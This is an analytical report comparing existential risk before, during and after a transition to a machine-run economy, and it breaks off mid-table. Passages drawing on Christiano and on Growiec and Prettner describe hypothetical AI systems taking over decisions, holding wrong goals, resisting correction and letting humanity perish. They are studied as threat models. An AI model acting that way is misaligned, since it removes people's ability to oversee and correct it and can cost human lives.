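# Is the Transition to an Economy Run by Machine Intelligence Riskier than the Periods Before and After It?

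## What is being compared, and what is the claim?

A machine-run economy is one in which machines do nearly all economically valuable work, including research, management and investment. No such economy exists today, though several AI companies openly aim to build systems that could run one. The transition is the period in which the machines' share of the work rises from small to nearly all. Many writers on the long-term future expect it to be the most dangerous period in human history, mainly because people would be giving power to systems they do not yet know how to control. Others argue that nobody has shown the transition to be the most dangerous period. The world before it already contains nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses, and the world after it may contain worse dangers.

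The risk in question is existential risk, the probability of an existential catastrophe over a stated period. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally lasting loss of most of the value the future could have had. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would cause extinction. A world dictatorship could cause a permanent loss without extinction if machines did its policing and soldiering so well that nobody could ever overthrow it. People would go on living, perhaps for millions of years, but would lose nearly everything a free civilisation might have achieved.

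Because of the word "lasting", a war that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt, even though it would be the worst event in history. The researcher Ben Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, called this perspective somewhat callous, but accepted that even a mid-sized war by historical standards might have little effect in the very long run.

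The comparison also depends on how broad the definition is. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a set of conference slides, uses a narrower one: a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently brings global welfare to about zero. The dictatorship might not count under that definition if its subjects lived tolerably well. Existing dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, probably make up a larger share of the total risk under the narrow definition. The wider definition adds outcomes in which people survive but lose their say, many of which require machines powerful enough to take it from them. Switching between the definitions can therefore change how the periods rank without any new evidence. The rest of this report uses the wider one.

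### What a machine-run economy would be like

The economic picture comes from *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He put the chance of human-level AI in his lifetime at more than one in five, and thought such AI would most change growth, wages, and whose values shape the future.

Christiano expects growth rates to rise at least tenfold, with some four-year periods bringing more change than the last two hundred years, partly because machines would do the research that improves machines. Suppose a year of human effort halves the cost of doing some task by computer. If machines then supply the effort, and work twice as fast for the same money, the next halving takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. These intervals add up to one year, so infinitely many halvings would happen within that year. Christiano does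 not believe this literally, because research runs into diminishing returns and a cheaper machine is not always a faster one. But he expects the process to slow down only well past human level.

Growth could speed up even if technology stood still. An economy that depends on human labour can outgrow its workforce for long only by getting more out of each worker, whereas one that runs on robots can expand as fast as robots can build more robots, until resources run short. There is also some weaker evidence from history. The world economy took more than 1,500 years to double in size about ten thousand years ago, around 150 years in the 17th century and around 15 in the 20th. Christiano concludes from this only that much faster growth should not surprise us. One reader of the essay objected that the low yields on long-term government bonds at the time implied that investors did not expect such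 growth. Another replied that markets get almost no feedback on thirty-year forecasts, so their prices mostly reflect conventional opinion.

Human wages would fall, probably very far. Machines may raise the pay of the people who work alongside them for a while, much as carriages made horses more useful, but would eventually replace those workers. Most people would not work, and those who stayed rich would do so mainly by owning machines. Christiano thinks that faster growth and lower wages would together do more good than harm.

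His third impact bears most directly on existential risk. He argues that humans are now nearly the only force pushing the future in a chosen direction, since things like asteroids and tectonic plates change the world without any goal. Automated decision-making could end that. PepsiCo, his example, serves human interests today because it consists of people working together under a legal duty to other people. A PepsiCo run by machines might pursue profit as an end in itself, whether or not any human cared about the result. Oversight would get harder as the machine workforce grew. Christiano imagines some fraction of 7 billion people trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and later 70 trillion. Even if everyone alive took part, each person would have to manage the equivalent of a thousand workers, and later ten thousand.

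He also doubts that people would resist much. He thinks most people do not much care whether the agents that hold resources in the far future share their values, and that machines could make a plausible case for equal moral standing. If the result were permanent, and most of the world's resources went to ends that nobody finds worthwhile, it would be an existential catastrophe even if no one died. Christiano calls this the most speculative part of his argument. He also thinks this impact is the easiest of the three to prevent by coordination, and the most important in the long run.

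Christiano thinks none of the three changes is likely to come in jumps. Growth has been accelerating for a long time. Wages would begin to fall, unevenly, long before everyone became unemployable, and firms already make decisions that no single person in them would make. If he is right, any start date for the transition is partly a convention, and it is harder to treat the transition as a single event, like the first test of a bomb. But a gradual process can still pass a point of no return, and fewer people may notice when it does. Christiano's essay describes the economic background to the dispute but takes no side in it, since he does not compare how dangerous the periods are.

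### Where the periods begin and end

The period before the transition starts in 1945, with the arrival of nuclear weapons. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, holds that these weapons brought a real risk of human extinction, and that man-made risks now exceed all natural ones combined. An earlier start would tilt the comparison by including hundreds of thousands of years when nature was almost the only threat to humanity's survival. The average yearly risk would then be tiny, and any modern period would look far more dangerous by comparison.

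This first period ends when machines do a material share of the economy's work. The transition then runs until they do nearly all of it, and the period after has no fixed end. "Material" and "nearly all" are loose terms, but tighter ones would not help much, because the machines' share depends on whether one counts tasks or spending. Things that machines produce in bulk tend to become cheap, so machines could do most of the tasks in an economy while accounting for a much smaller share of spending.

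Late 2026 belongs at the end of the first period or the start of the second, depending on whether one looks at the wider economy or at AI research. In the wider economy, AI is still mostly a tool. The polling firm Gallup reports that as of August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI daily in their jobs, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* suggests that the gains come more in individual tasks than in how whole workplaces run. Machines are still far from doing a material share of the economy's work, since most of the employees who use AI daily still do the job themselves. AI research is further along. Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that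 take two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of trained models), according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*. OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development. Claude's reported share of Anthropic's research is harder to dismiss as a sign of the second period than daily AI use by employees, and research is where Christiano's acceleration would start.

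Some disasters would begin in one period and end in another. Suppose that companies deploy machines with hidden aims during the transition, and the machines seize control fifty years later, when the transition is over. The sensible rule is to date a catastrophe to the moment when it becomes irreversible. If people could have switched the machines off for most of those fifty years, the catastrophe belongs to the period after the transition. If they lost that ability during the transition, it belongs to the transition, even if life still seemed normal. Without such a rule, two writers could assign the same disaster to different periods, and each would think the evidence favoured their view.

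### The claim and its rivals

The comparison is between the existential risk of the transition to an economy run by machine intelligence and the existential risk of the periods before and after it. The transition is the most dangerous period only if its risk is greater than both of the others. The claim is that the evidence does not show this.

Someone can therefore grant that the transition is more dangerous than the Cold War and still withhold judgment on the claim, because we know too little about the period after the transition. Confidence in both comparisons together can be lower than confidence in either one. A person who is 80% sure that the transition is riskier than the period before it, and 60% sure that it is riskier than the period after it, can be at most 60% sure of both, and only 40% sure if the two comparisons are never both wrong.

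The claim is that a well-informed person should not be much more than 50% confident that the transition to a machine-run economy is riskier than the periods before and after it. Claiming only that this is unproven would be uninteresting, because nobody has lived through such a transition and no view about it can be proved.

Two stronger claims are easy to mistake for this one. The first is that the three risks are equal, which would need its own evidence, because not knowing which risk is largest is no reason to think they are the same. The second is that the transition's risk is low, which is about the size of that risk rather than how it compares with the others. If each period carried a 10% risk over its whole length, the transition would be no riskier than the other two, but humanity's chance of getting through all three would be only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

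The most popular rival view is that risk peaks during the transition. It often relies on the idea of a time of perils, a limited period of unusually high risk followed by a lasting fall to a very low level, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace to the philosopher Derek Parfit, the astronomer Carl Sagan and Ord. The perils on their list include nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change as well as AI, so the dangerous time began well before the transition. If the idea is right, A is small, but whether T also exceeds B depends on how much of the danger comes from AI.

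Another rival claim is that the risk peaks after the transition, and Ord's warning could support it. He expects the risk to grow with each century that technological progress continues unless we make serious efforts to protect humanity, and machines that did the research could fit centuries of progress into far less time. But a civilisation with such machines might also protect itself far better than ours does.

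Several writers come close to the claim without making it. Garfinkel doubted that living through enormous change necessarily lets people steer the long-run future. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well, for example, could probably have done little with a foreseeable effect on the world today. But this doubt is about leverage, which requires foresight as well as high stakes, so a period can be deadly even if nobody has a good way to make it safer.

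The economist Robin Hanson (2023) argues in *AI fear is mostly fear of future* that human cultures are very plastic, that they have changed at rates that roughly track technological and economic change, and that those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Our descendants would then soon hold values very different from ours even without AI, so part of the loss that people fear from the transition would have come anyway. The weak point is the fiftyfold speed-up. Christiano's comparison of four years with two hundred implies the same figure, but he gets it largely from automation, and it is hard to see what else would produce it. Hanson's argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the speed-up would happen without AI. His argument is stronger against the hope that A is small, because values could keep drifting long after machines had taken over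 the work. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges that hope more directly in *High risk, low reward*. He thinks it unlikely that we live in a time of perils, which means that later risk could stay high, but not that it would exceed the transition's.

The choice between these positions depends on several considerations:

- Danger may build up with time spent in a condition (state risk) or come with a change that happens once (step risk), which matters because the three periods differ so much in length.
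- Earlier economic transitions, such as industrialisation, may or may not have been more dangerous than the times around them.
- Giving decisions to machines may be a gamble that humanity takes only once, with AI takeover, meaning AI systems in control of the future against human wishes, as one way to lose it.
- Institutions and defences may fall behind; Garfinkel lists accidental escalation and misjudged rivals among the hazards of rapid change.
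- Faster progress may raise the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, and yet lower the total risk by shortening the stay at each level of technology, as Aschenbrenner and Trammell argue in a 2024 paper, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*.
- Machines that do nearly all the work may make the world lastingly safe, or leave it with a steady level of danger that adds up over a very long time.
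- Forecasters have put numbers on some of these risks, and those numbers are only as good as forecasts of events without precedent can be.

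## How can the risks of periods of different length be compared?

The period before the transition has lasted about eighty years so far, the transition might take ten years or fifty, and the period after it has no fixed end. Small yearly risks add up, so a long period with a low yearly risk can carry more total risk than a short period with a high yearly risk. Anyone who calls one period riskier than another needs to say whether they mean per year, in total, or by some other measure.

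### Yearly risk and total risk

The hazard rate, usually written δ, is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If δ stays at 0.1% a year, a civilisation has a 99.9% chance of surviving any given year once it reaches it. Its chance of surviving a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. The risk over the century is therefore about 9.5%, slightly less than the 10% sum of the yearly risks, because a civilisation can be destroyed only once.

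Hazard rates change over time, so the general formula has to allow for that. During a very short time dt, the probability of having survived, S, shrinks by the fraction δ dt. Repeating this step across a whole period gives

S = exp(−∫ δ dt)

Here exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets, and ∫ δ dt is the hazard rate added up over the period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this sum cumulative risk. It is the area under a graph of the hazard rate against time, so a long period with a low hazard rate can have the same cumulative risk as a short period with a high one.

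Cumulative risk, unlike a probability, can be larger than one. A cumulative risk of 0.1 means a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, 1 means 63% and 3 means 95%. It is convenient because it adds up across periods. Two periods with a cumulative risk of 0.1 each have a total of 0.2, which means an 18.1% chance of catastrophe. Adding their 9.5% chances would give 19%, which is slightly too high.

An example with invented numbers shows how far the measures can come apart:

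| | Before | Transition | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard rate per year | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Length in years | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Cumulative risk | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of catastrophe in the period | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Doublings of the economy | 5 | 10 | none |
| Cumulative risk per doubling | 0.02 | 0.01 | no meaning |

Per year, this transition is ten times as risky as the period before it and a hundred times as risky as the period after. But over their full lengths, the three periods are equally risky. The transition can therefore be both the most dangerous decade in history and no more dangerous than the century before it.

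The 9.5% risk for each period assumes that civilisation has reached the start of that period. Seen from the start of the first period, the chances that a catastrophe falls in each of the three are 9.5%, 8.6% and 7.8%, because civilisation may not reach the later ones. With larger risks, this effect can reverse the ranking of the periods. If the transition carried a 50% risk and the period after it 60%, a catastrophe would be more likely to fall in the transition (50%) than in the later period (30%), because civilisation would have only a 50% chance of reaching the later period. Comparing how dangerous the periods are therefore requires assuming that civilisation is intact at the start of each.

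Dividing the risk by growth instead of time gives another ranking. In the example, the economy doubles every twenty years before the transition and every year during it, and the transition is half as risky per doubling as the period before it. The reason to divide by growth is that danger may come from change itself, which years measure poorly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss such a case, in which each proportional advance in technology carries the same risk however fast it comes.

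Measuring risk per doubling makes any fast-growing economy look safe. *Three impacts of machine intelligence* gives doubling times of 150 years in the 17th century and 15 in the 20th. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the risk per doubling would have fallen from about 14% to 1.5%, even though the risk each year had not changed. The measure also breaks down when growth ends. An economy that doubled every year for a thousand years would finish about 10^301 times its original size, which no supply of matter and energy could plausibly support. Growth after the transition must therefore eventually slow to almost nothing, and calculating risk per doubling would then mean dividing by a number close to zero.

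The example's length of 1,000 years is arbitrary, and this choice greatly affects the total risk for the period after the transition. At 0.01% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5% over 1,000 years, 63% over 10,000 and more than 99.99% over 100,000. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out that any constant annual risk of extinction makes extinction certain eventually, with an expected wait of one divided by that risk, or 10,000 years in this example.

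Uncertainty about the annual risk makes surviving a very long period more likely than the average risk implies. Suppose someone thinks the period after the transition is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a risk of 0.02% a year. Their average is 0.01% a year, which the formula turns into a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years. The correct figure is 57%, because there is an even chance that the period carries no risk at all. At such low rates, the difference would be negligible over a decade or a century.

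### State risk and step risk

The formula treats all danger as accumulating with time, but some dangers do not. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. As the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, a state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. Asteroids are the standard example. If nobody can deflect them, the chance that a large one hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029. A step risk comes from a particular change, and its size does not generally depend on how long the change takes. Ord and others call this "transition risk", which is confusing here because the transition to a machine-run economy could contain both kinds.

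The first use of a new technology can be a step risk. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, describes the first detonation of an atomic bomb as the first man-made existential risk, because there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Delaying the test by ten years would not have changed that danger, except by giving physicists more time to check their calculations. The danger ended once the bomb had gone off without igniting the atmosphere. The same invention also created a state risk, the danger of nuclear war, which has lasted for the roughly eighty years that countries have had the weapons.

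Nuclear war is man-made but mainly a state risk. This also counts against an inference on the EA Forum page, which links natural risks with states and man-made risks with steps, and concludes that most existential risk comes from steps because man-made risks are larger.

The usefulness of the transition's yearly rate depends on whether its risk is a state risk or a step risk. If the 9.5% in the example is a step risk, arising from a single irreversible decision to hand control to machines, stretching the transition from ten years to twenty would halve the average yearly rate without changing the total chance of catastrophe. A low yearly rate may then mean only that a dangerous change is happening slowly. If the 9.5% is instead a state risk, arising from ten years of living with badly controlled machines, stretching the transition to twenty years would leave the yearly rate at 1% and raise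 the total to 18%.

A high yearly rate can mislead too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. Without the operation, the patient has a small risk of dying each day, which accumulates. The operation carries a much higher risk of dying immediately, but gives the patient many more years of life if it succeeds. If, to use invented numbers, the operation carries a 3% risk of death and the disease 0.3% a day, then the day of the operation is ten times as dangerous as an ordinary day, but about ten days of waiting carry as much risk as the surgery. The higher risk on that one day is therefore not, by itself, a good reason to refuse the operation.

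Bostrom is concerned in that paper with the life expectancy of people alive today, so much of what he counts against waiting is death from ageing and disease, which is not an existential risk. The analogy therefore applies to existential risk only to the extent that the world without superintelligence is itself in danger of a catastrophe.

Bostrom's earlier view was closer to the idea that the transition is the dangerous part. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's post on his 2014 book, he judged the state risk of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI. This comparison depends on how long the period before advanced AI lasts. If the state risk were 0.1% a year, it would add up to about 5% over fifty years and about 18% over two hundred, so a step risk of 10% would exceed the fifty-year risk but not the two-hundred-year risk.

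### Where one period ends and the next begins

All of these calculations assume that someone has already marked off the periods. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) shows why that is a problem. It considers the argument that AI is especially worth influencing because it will affect the world more than other developments will, and objects that it is unclear what counts as one development. Modern science might be one, or a particular tweak to an algorithm, or global agriculture surviving for another year. A development gets bigger as more is lumped into it, so it is unclear what it means to call any one of them especially big.

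The same is true of periods. Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview that the atomic bomb took humanity into an era he calls the precipice, which he believes is the most dangerous humanity will ever encounter. Like the time of perils, this era includes both nuclear weapons and AI, so it spans the first two periods. Merging those two periods in the example above gives a risk of 18%, almost twice that of the period after, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

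Even a modest change in the transition's dates can raise its total risk while lowering its average yearly rate, which is a good reason to give both. If a historian starts the transition in the example twenty years earlier, arguing that machines were already taking over clerical work by then, it lasts thirty years. Its total risk rises from 9.5% to 11.3%, while the total for the period before falls to 7.7%. But the transition's average yearly rate drops from 1% to 0.4%, because the added years were fairly safe.

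Bostrom, like Christiano, accepts that the change may be gradual, but he thinks the lessons of a model with a single launch should still apply. They may apply to the decision whether to go ahead, but they do not determine which years belong to the transition.

AI Impacts also objects that it is unclear what AI's impact is being compared with. It could be a world without any AI, or one that stays much like today's forever. A comparison of periods raises a similar question, which is whether to count all the risk during the transition or only the risk the transition causes. For example, a border dispute could lead to nuclear war in those ten years for reasons unrelated to machines. If the old hazard of 0.1% a year continued throughout, it would account for 0.01 of the transition's cumulative risk of 0.1, and the changes brought by machines would account for the other 0.09. Growiec and Prettner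 count only risks that originate from AI, which makes sense because they ask how much AI risk to accept in exchange for faster growth. A comparison of periods has to include risks from every source, because it measures the chance of failing to get through each period for any reason.

### Causes in one period, harm in the next

The previous section dated a catastrophe to the moment when it becomes irreversible. Growiec and Prettner describe scenarios that show why this rule matters. Their scenarios begin when machines take over the main decisions, whether or not people hand them over willingly, and they expect the takeover to be permanent. In one scenario, the machines' goal leaves out something people need, such as fresh water or oxygen. Nothing bad happens at first, because there is not yet any technology for producing what the machines value without also producing what people need. Once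 the machines discover that technology, they stop supplying what people need and everyone dies.

The deaths in this story may come long after the transition, but under the rule the catastrophe counts as happening at the time of the takeover. In an economy where machines also do the managing, the takeover would probably happen during the transition.

A good deal of risk can move from one period to another in this way. Growiec and Prettner distinguish machines that have the wrong goals from the start from machines whose goals seem good at first but later turn out to be wrong and can no longer be corrected. In one illustration, they assign a 50% chance to each of four events: advanced AI arrives, it takes over, its goals are wrong from the start and, if they are not, they resist correction later. Wrong goals from the start then contribute 12.5% and later failures 6.25%, for a total of about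 19%. Dating catastrophes by when the deaths occur would probably put that 6.25%, a third of the total, in the period after the transition. The economist Chad Jones avoids the issue in his models by treating the development of such AI as a one-off risk.

The rule needs refining for cases where a takeover locks in a danger but leaves the outcome to chance. In another of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, economic growth has dangerous side effects, such as pollution or a rising chance of war, and machines with unchangeable goals do nothing to limit them. Humanity then faces some chance of extinction each year. Unless the loss of control has already deprived humanity of most of its future, it seems best to count each year's risk in the year when people face it. Otherwise even a tiny permanent hazard would count as a catastrophe that had already happened, because it would eventually kill everyone.

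Gradual harms are harder still to date. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates decisive AI catastrophes from accumulative ones. If people slowly lost any real say in how the world is run, there might be a point of no return that nobody could identify even afterwards. Dividing the risk between periods by the chance that this point falls in each is probably the best option. For example, if there is a 5% risk of such a loss, and a 40% chance that its point of no return would fall within the transition, two percentage points belong to the transition and three to the period after.

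### Which measure suits which decision

The yearly rate is most useful to people deciding what to do now. A government setting this year's budget for pandemic defences, for example, needs to know how dangerous the coming year is. The yearly rate also helps in deciding whether to delay a risky step, because each year of delay adds another year of the existing state risk.

Risk per doubling is useful to someone deciding how fast to pursue a given amount of growth. In the example, ten doublings at the old pace would take two hundred years and carry an 18% risk, compared with 9.5% at the pace of the transition. This comparison makes the strong assumption that the hazard rate at each pace stays the same throughout.

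Humanity's chance of survival depends on the total risk in each period. In the example, the chance of surviving all three periods is 74%. Removing all the risk from any one of them would raise it to 82%, though this would take ten years of work in the transition and a thousand in the period after. Because an existential catastrophe is permanent, what is lost depends little on whether the risk was concentrated or spread out.

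Comparing total risk also has a bias, which is that it makes longer periods look more dangerous. If the period after the transition lasts long enough, any persistent hazard will make it the riskiest of the three, even if the risk in each century is low. Comparing the risk per year is a useful check on this bias.

"Riskier" can mean at least three things: a higher yearly rate, a higher total or a higher risk per doubling. From here on, this report uses it to mean a higher total risk over the whole period for a civilisation that reaches the start of that period. It also gives the yearly rate where an estimate exists. Any total for the period after the transition also needs a stated number of years.

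## How dangerous were earlier periods, including earlier economic transitions?

Before the transition, humans faced the same natural dangers they always had, such as asteroids, eruptions and new diseases. Humanity has never gone extinct, so researchers cannot calculate the risk by counting past cases. Adding up the known hazards would miss any that scientists have not discovered. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) avoid both problems by using humanity's survival so far to put an upper bound on the total risk.

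### Natural extinction

Suppose that nature has always had the same yearly chance, μ, of wiping humanity out. By the survival formula in the previous section, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have lasted about 200,000 years. If μ were 1 in 14,000, the chance of getting this far would have been about one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat any higher rate as almost impossible. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, which makes higher rates unlikely but not absurd. (The one in ten is the chance of such a long record at that rate. It does not mean there is a 10% chance that the rate is that high.)

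A longer record gives a tighter bound:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk is probably below | Yearly risk is almost certainly below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Emergence of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

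The longer records require stronger assumptions. Starting from the Moroccan skull means assuming that it belonged to a modern human, though it may have some primitive features. Starting from the Neanderthal split or the origin of the genus means assuming that our ancestors faced the same risk of extinction as we do. That is doubtful for the genus, because for much of those two million years it included several human species at once and could survive the loss of any one of them, whereas only one species remains today. The safest figure for our own species is therefore 1 in 87,000, though the true rate could easily be far lower.

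All the bounds also assume that natural dangers have not grown. Most have probably shrunk, since people are now more numerous, more widespread and better equipped. Disease is the main worry, because modern travel can carry a local outbreak around the world. But modern conditions would have to multiply the danger from natural disease at least 14 times on the weakest bound, and at least 870 times on the strongest "probable" one, to raise its yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000, and most of that risk would then be man-made.

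Extinction rates among other species provide a check on estimates of humanity's natural extinction risk. High estimates for mammals are about 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence, and several estimates are well below one. The median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record, which implies a yearly risk of around one in a million. The largest natural disasters are mostly rarer still. Asteroids at least five kilometres across arrive about once in six million years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

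One estimate is that volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen once every 17,000 years, which is close to the weakest bound on the extinction rate. But human communities in South Africa thrived through the worst eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time. Eruptions of that size therefore probably rarely threaten extinction.

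A more basic objection is that only survivors can study their past. If a species needs 200,000 years to become capable of dating fossils, anyone who dates them will find that their species has survived at least that long, however dangerous the world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could matter. In their simplest model, a species has the same chance each year of becoming capable of science. Even if this usually takes vastly longer than 200,000 years, the bounds weaken by less than a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world the few species that developed science would have done so quickly. If extinction usually came within about 1,000 years, those species would typically look back on about 1,000 years of history.

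These bounds on the natural extinction rate fail only if science takes a long and almost fixed time to develop. In that case, if the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have survived 200,000 years against odds of hundreds of millions to one. This explanation is better only if science was even less likely to develop early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Their argument seems right, and it implies that natural causes have probably added less than 0.1 percentage points to the total extinction risk since 1945.

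### Nuclear war

Humanity has no comparable record of surviving dangers it created. No nuclear war has occurred in the 81 years since the bombing of Nagasaki, but by the same one-in-ten test, this excludes only yearly rates above about 2.8%. At a rate of 2%, the chance of getting through those years without a nuclear war would still have been about one in five.

Researchers therefore rely on other methods. Harvard's Belfer Center lists formal models, scenarios, wargames and surveys, and notes that each has limitations. A wargame, for example, can show how officials might escalate a crisis, but not how often crises will occur. Surveys at least produce numbers that can be compared. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, ran the largest one so far and collected earlier ones. Here are the median answers, converted to yearly rates:

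| Who answered | Event | Yearly probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 0.7% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 2.2% |
| 50 security experts, 2015 | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 0.2% |
| 110 nuclear experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons by 2045 | 0.25% |
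| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 0.05% |
| Sample of the US public, 2024 | The same | 0.5% |

Some of the spread comes from differences between the questions, since a single nuclear attack is much more likely than a war that kills 10 million people. But even when the experts and the superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) answered the same question in 2024, their medians differed by a factor of five. According to Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year*, Gross suggested a higher figure for nuclear war, 2% a year, but called it crude.

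The hazard rate has also varied a lot. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one in three was right, the crisis carried as much risk of war as 160 years at the experts' current estimate of 0.25% a year. An average over the period since 1945 could therefore depend mostly on a few weeks of crisis.

The present level of danger looks high by the standards of recent decades. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* expresses its judgement of global danger through the Doomsday Clock, which stands at 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, the closest ever, compared with 17 minutes in 1991, as the Carnegie Corporation notes. The clock doesn't measure probability, so we can't use it to work out how much more likely a war has become. The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues saw a 25% chance that China would invade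 Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* calculates that a 0.04% yearly chance of nuclear use adds up to a 1 in 33 chance by 2100, while a 1% yearly chance makes nuclear use by then more likely than not.

### From nuclear war to extinction

The best-known route from nuclear war to extinction is nuclear winter. Burning cities send up soot, and any that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can block sunlight for years. Crops then fail in countries that took no part in the war. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, an overview of the research, puts the coldest point two to three years after the war.

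Scientists largely agree that a great mass of soot at that height would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether it would get there. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that since the 1980s university and civilian government scientists have mostly expected severe cooling, while scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross argues that the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because a severe nuclear winter would make even a successful first strike suicidal. That interest may explain why the dispute has lasted so long, but it doesn't settle how high the smoke would rise.

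The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) also leaves the question open, because its committee found large gaps in knowledge at every step, from how many warheads countries would use, to how modern cities burn, to how trade would respond to failed harvests. The uncertainty grows with each step. The committee also noted that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer matches the world's arsenals. The largest scenario the committee considered has 2,000 warheads.

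Even the highest estimated death tolls fall short of extinction. energyskeptic's *Environmental effects of nuclear winter*, a blog post, mentions estimates of one to five billion deaths. The highest of these would leave about three billion people alive. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or have children. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, thinks nuclear war and climate change are unlikely to cause extinction and that pandemics are a bigger threat.

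The extinction risk from nuclear war depends almost entirely on how likely such a war is to end humanity. The experts put the chance of a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people at 0.25% a year. If one such war in 1,000 ended humanity, the yearly extinction risk would be 1 in 400,000, below the 1 in 87,000 bound on natural risk. If one in 100 did, the risk would be 1 in 40,000, above that bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, and they may well be right. But their nuclear example applies the one-in-1,000 figure to Kennedy's odds for 1962, which was not a typical year.

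These sums leave out a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Zach Freitas-Groff, 2023) cites a report for the Global Challenges Foundation that includes such a collapse and still puts the yearly risk from nuclear war at 1 in 2 million.

### Engineered pandemics and climate change

Freitas-Groff also adapts estimates for biological attacks from earlier research, putting the yearly chance that bioterrorism kills eight billion people at about 1 in 90,000 and the chance that biological warfare does so at about 1 in 380,000. Both estimates assume a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. No recorded attack has killed anywhere near eight billion people, so almost all of that curve is extrapolation. Freitas-Groff also dropped a subjective adjustment that had lowered the original estimates. The Global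 Challenges Foundation's figure for synthetic biology is one in a million a year, about eleven times lower than the bioterrorism figure.

For climate change, the Foundation's figure is 1 in 2 million a year, or 0.005% over a century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a much higher guess, a 1% chance that the planet eventually warms by 20 degrees and becomes largely uninhabitable. The two figures conflict less than they seem to if such warming would take much longer than a century. In that case, emissions from before the transition could cause deaths long after it, and a civilisation with far better technology might have time to prevent those deaths.

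If we take the higher figures and assume that one nuclear war in 100 would end humanity, the extinction risk since 1945 comes to about 0.4%. Nuclear war accounts for half of this, biological attacks for a quarter, and natural risks for most of the rest. Kennedy's odds for 1962 would add 0.3 percentage points or more. This estimate is very rough, and the existential risk would be higher if permanent collapse is more likely than extinction. Still, on these numbers the transition would not have to be very dangerous to be riskier than the eighty years before it. Someone who thinks the earlier period was just as dangerous has to assume a much higher chance of extinction or permanent collapse after a nuclear war, or a much higher biological risk, than these sources give.

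### Hanson's growth eras

Humanity has already been through two economic changes that might compare with the arrival of a machine-run economy, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two million years of estimated world output with three eras of steady exponential growth:

| Era | Doubling time | When it began to dominate |
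| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
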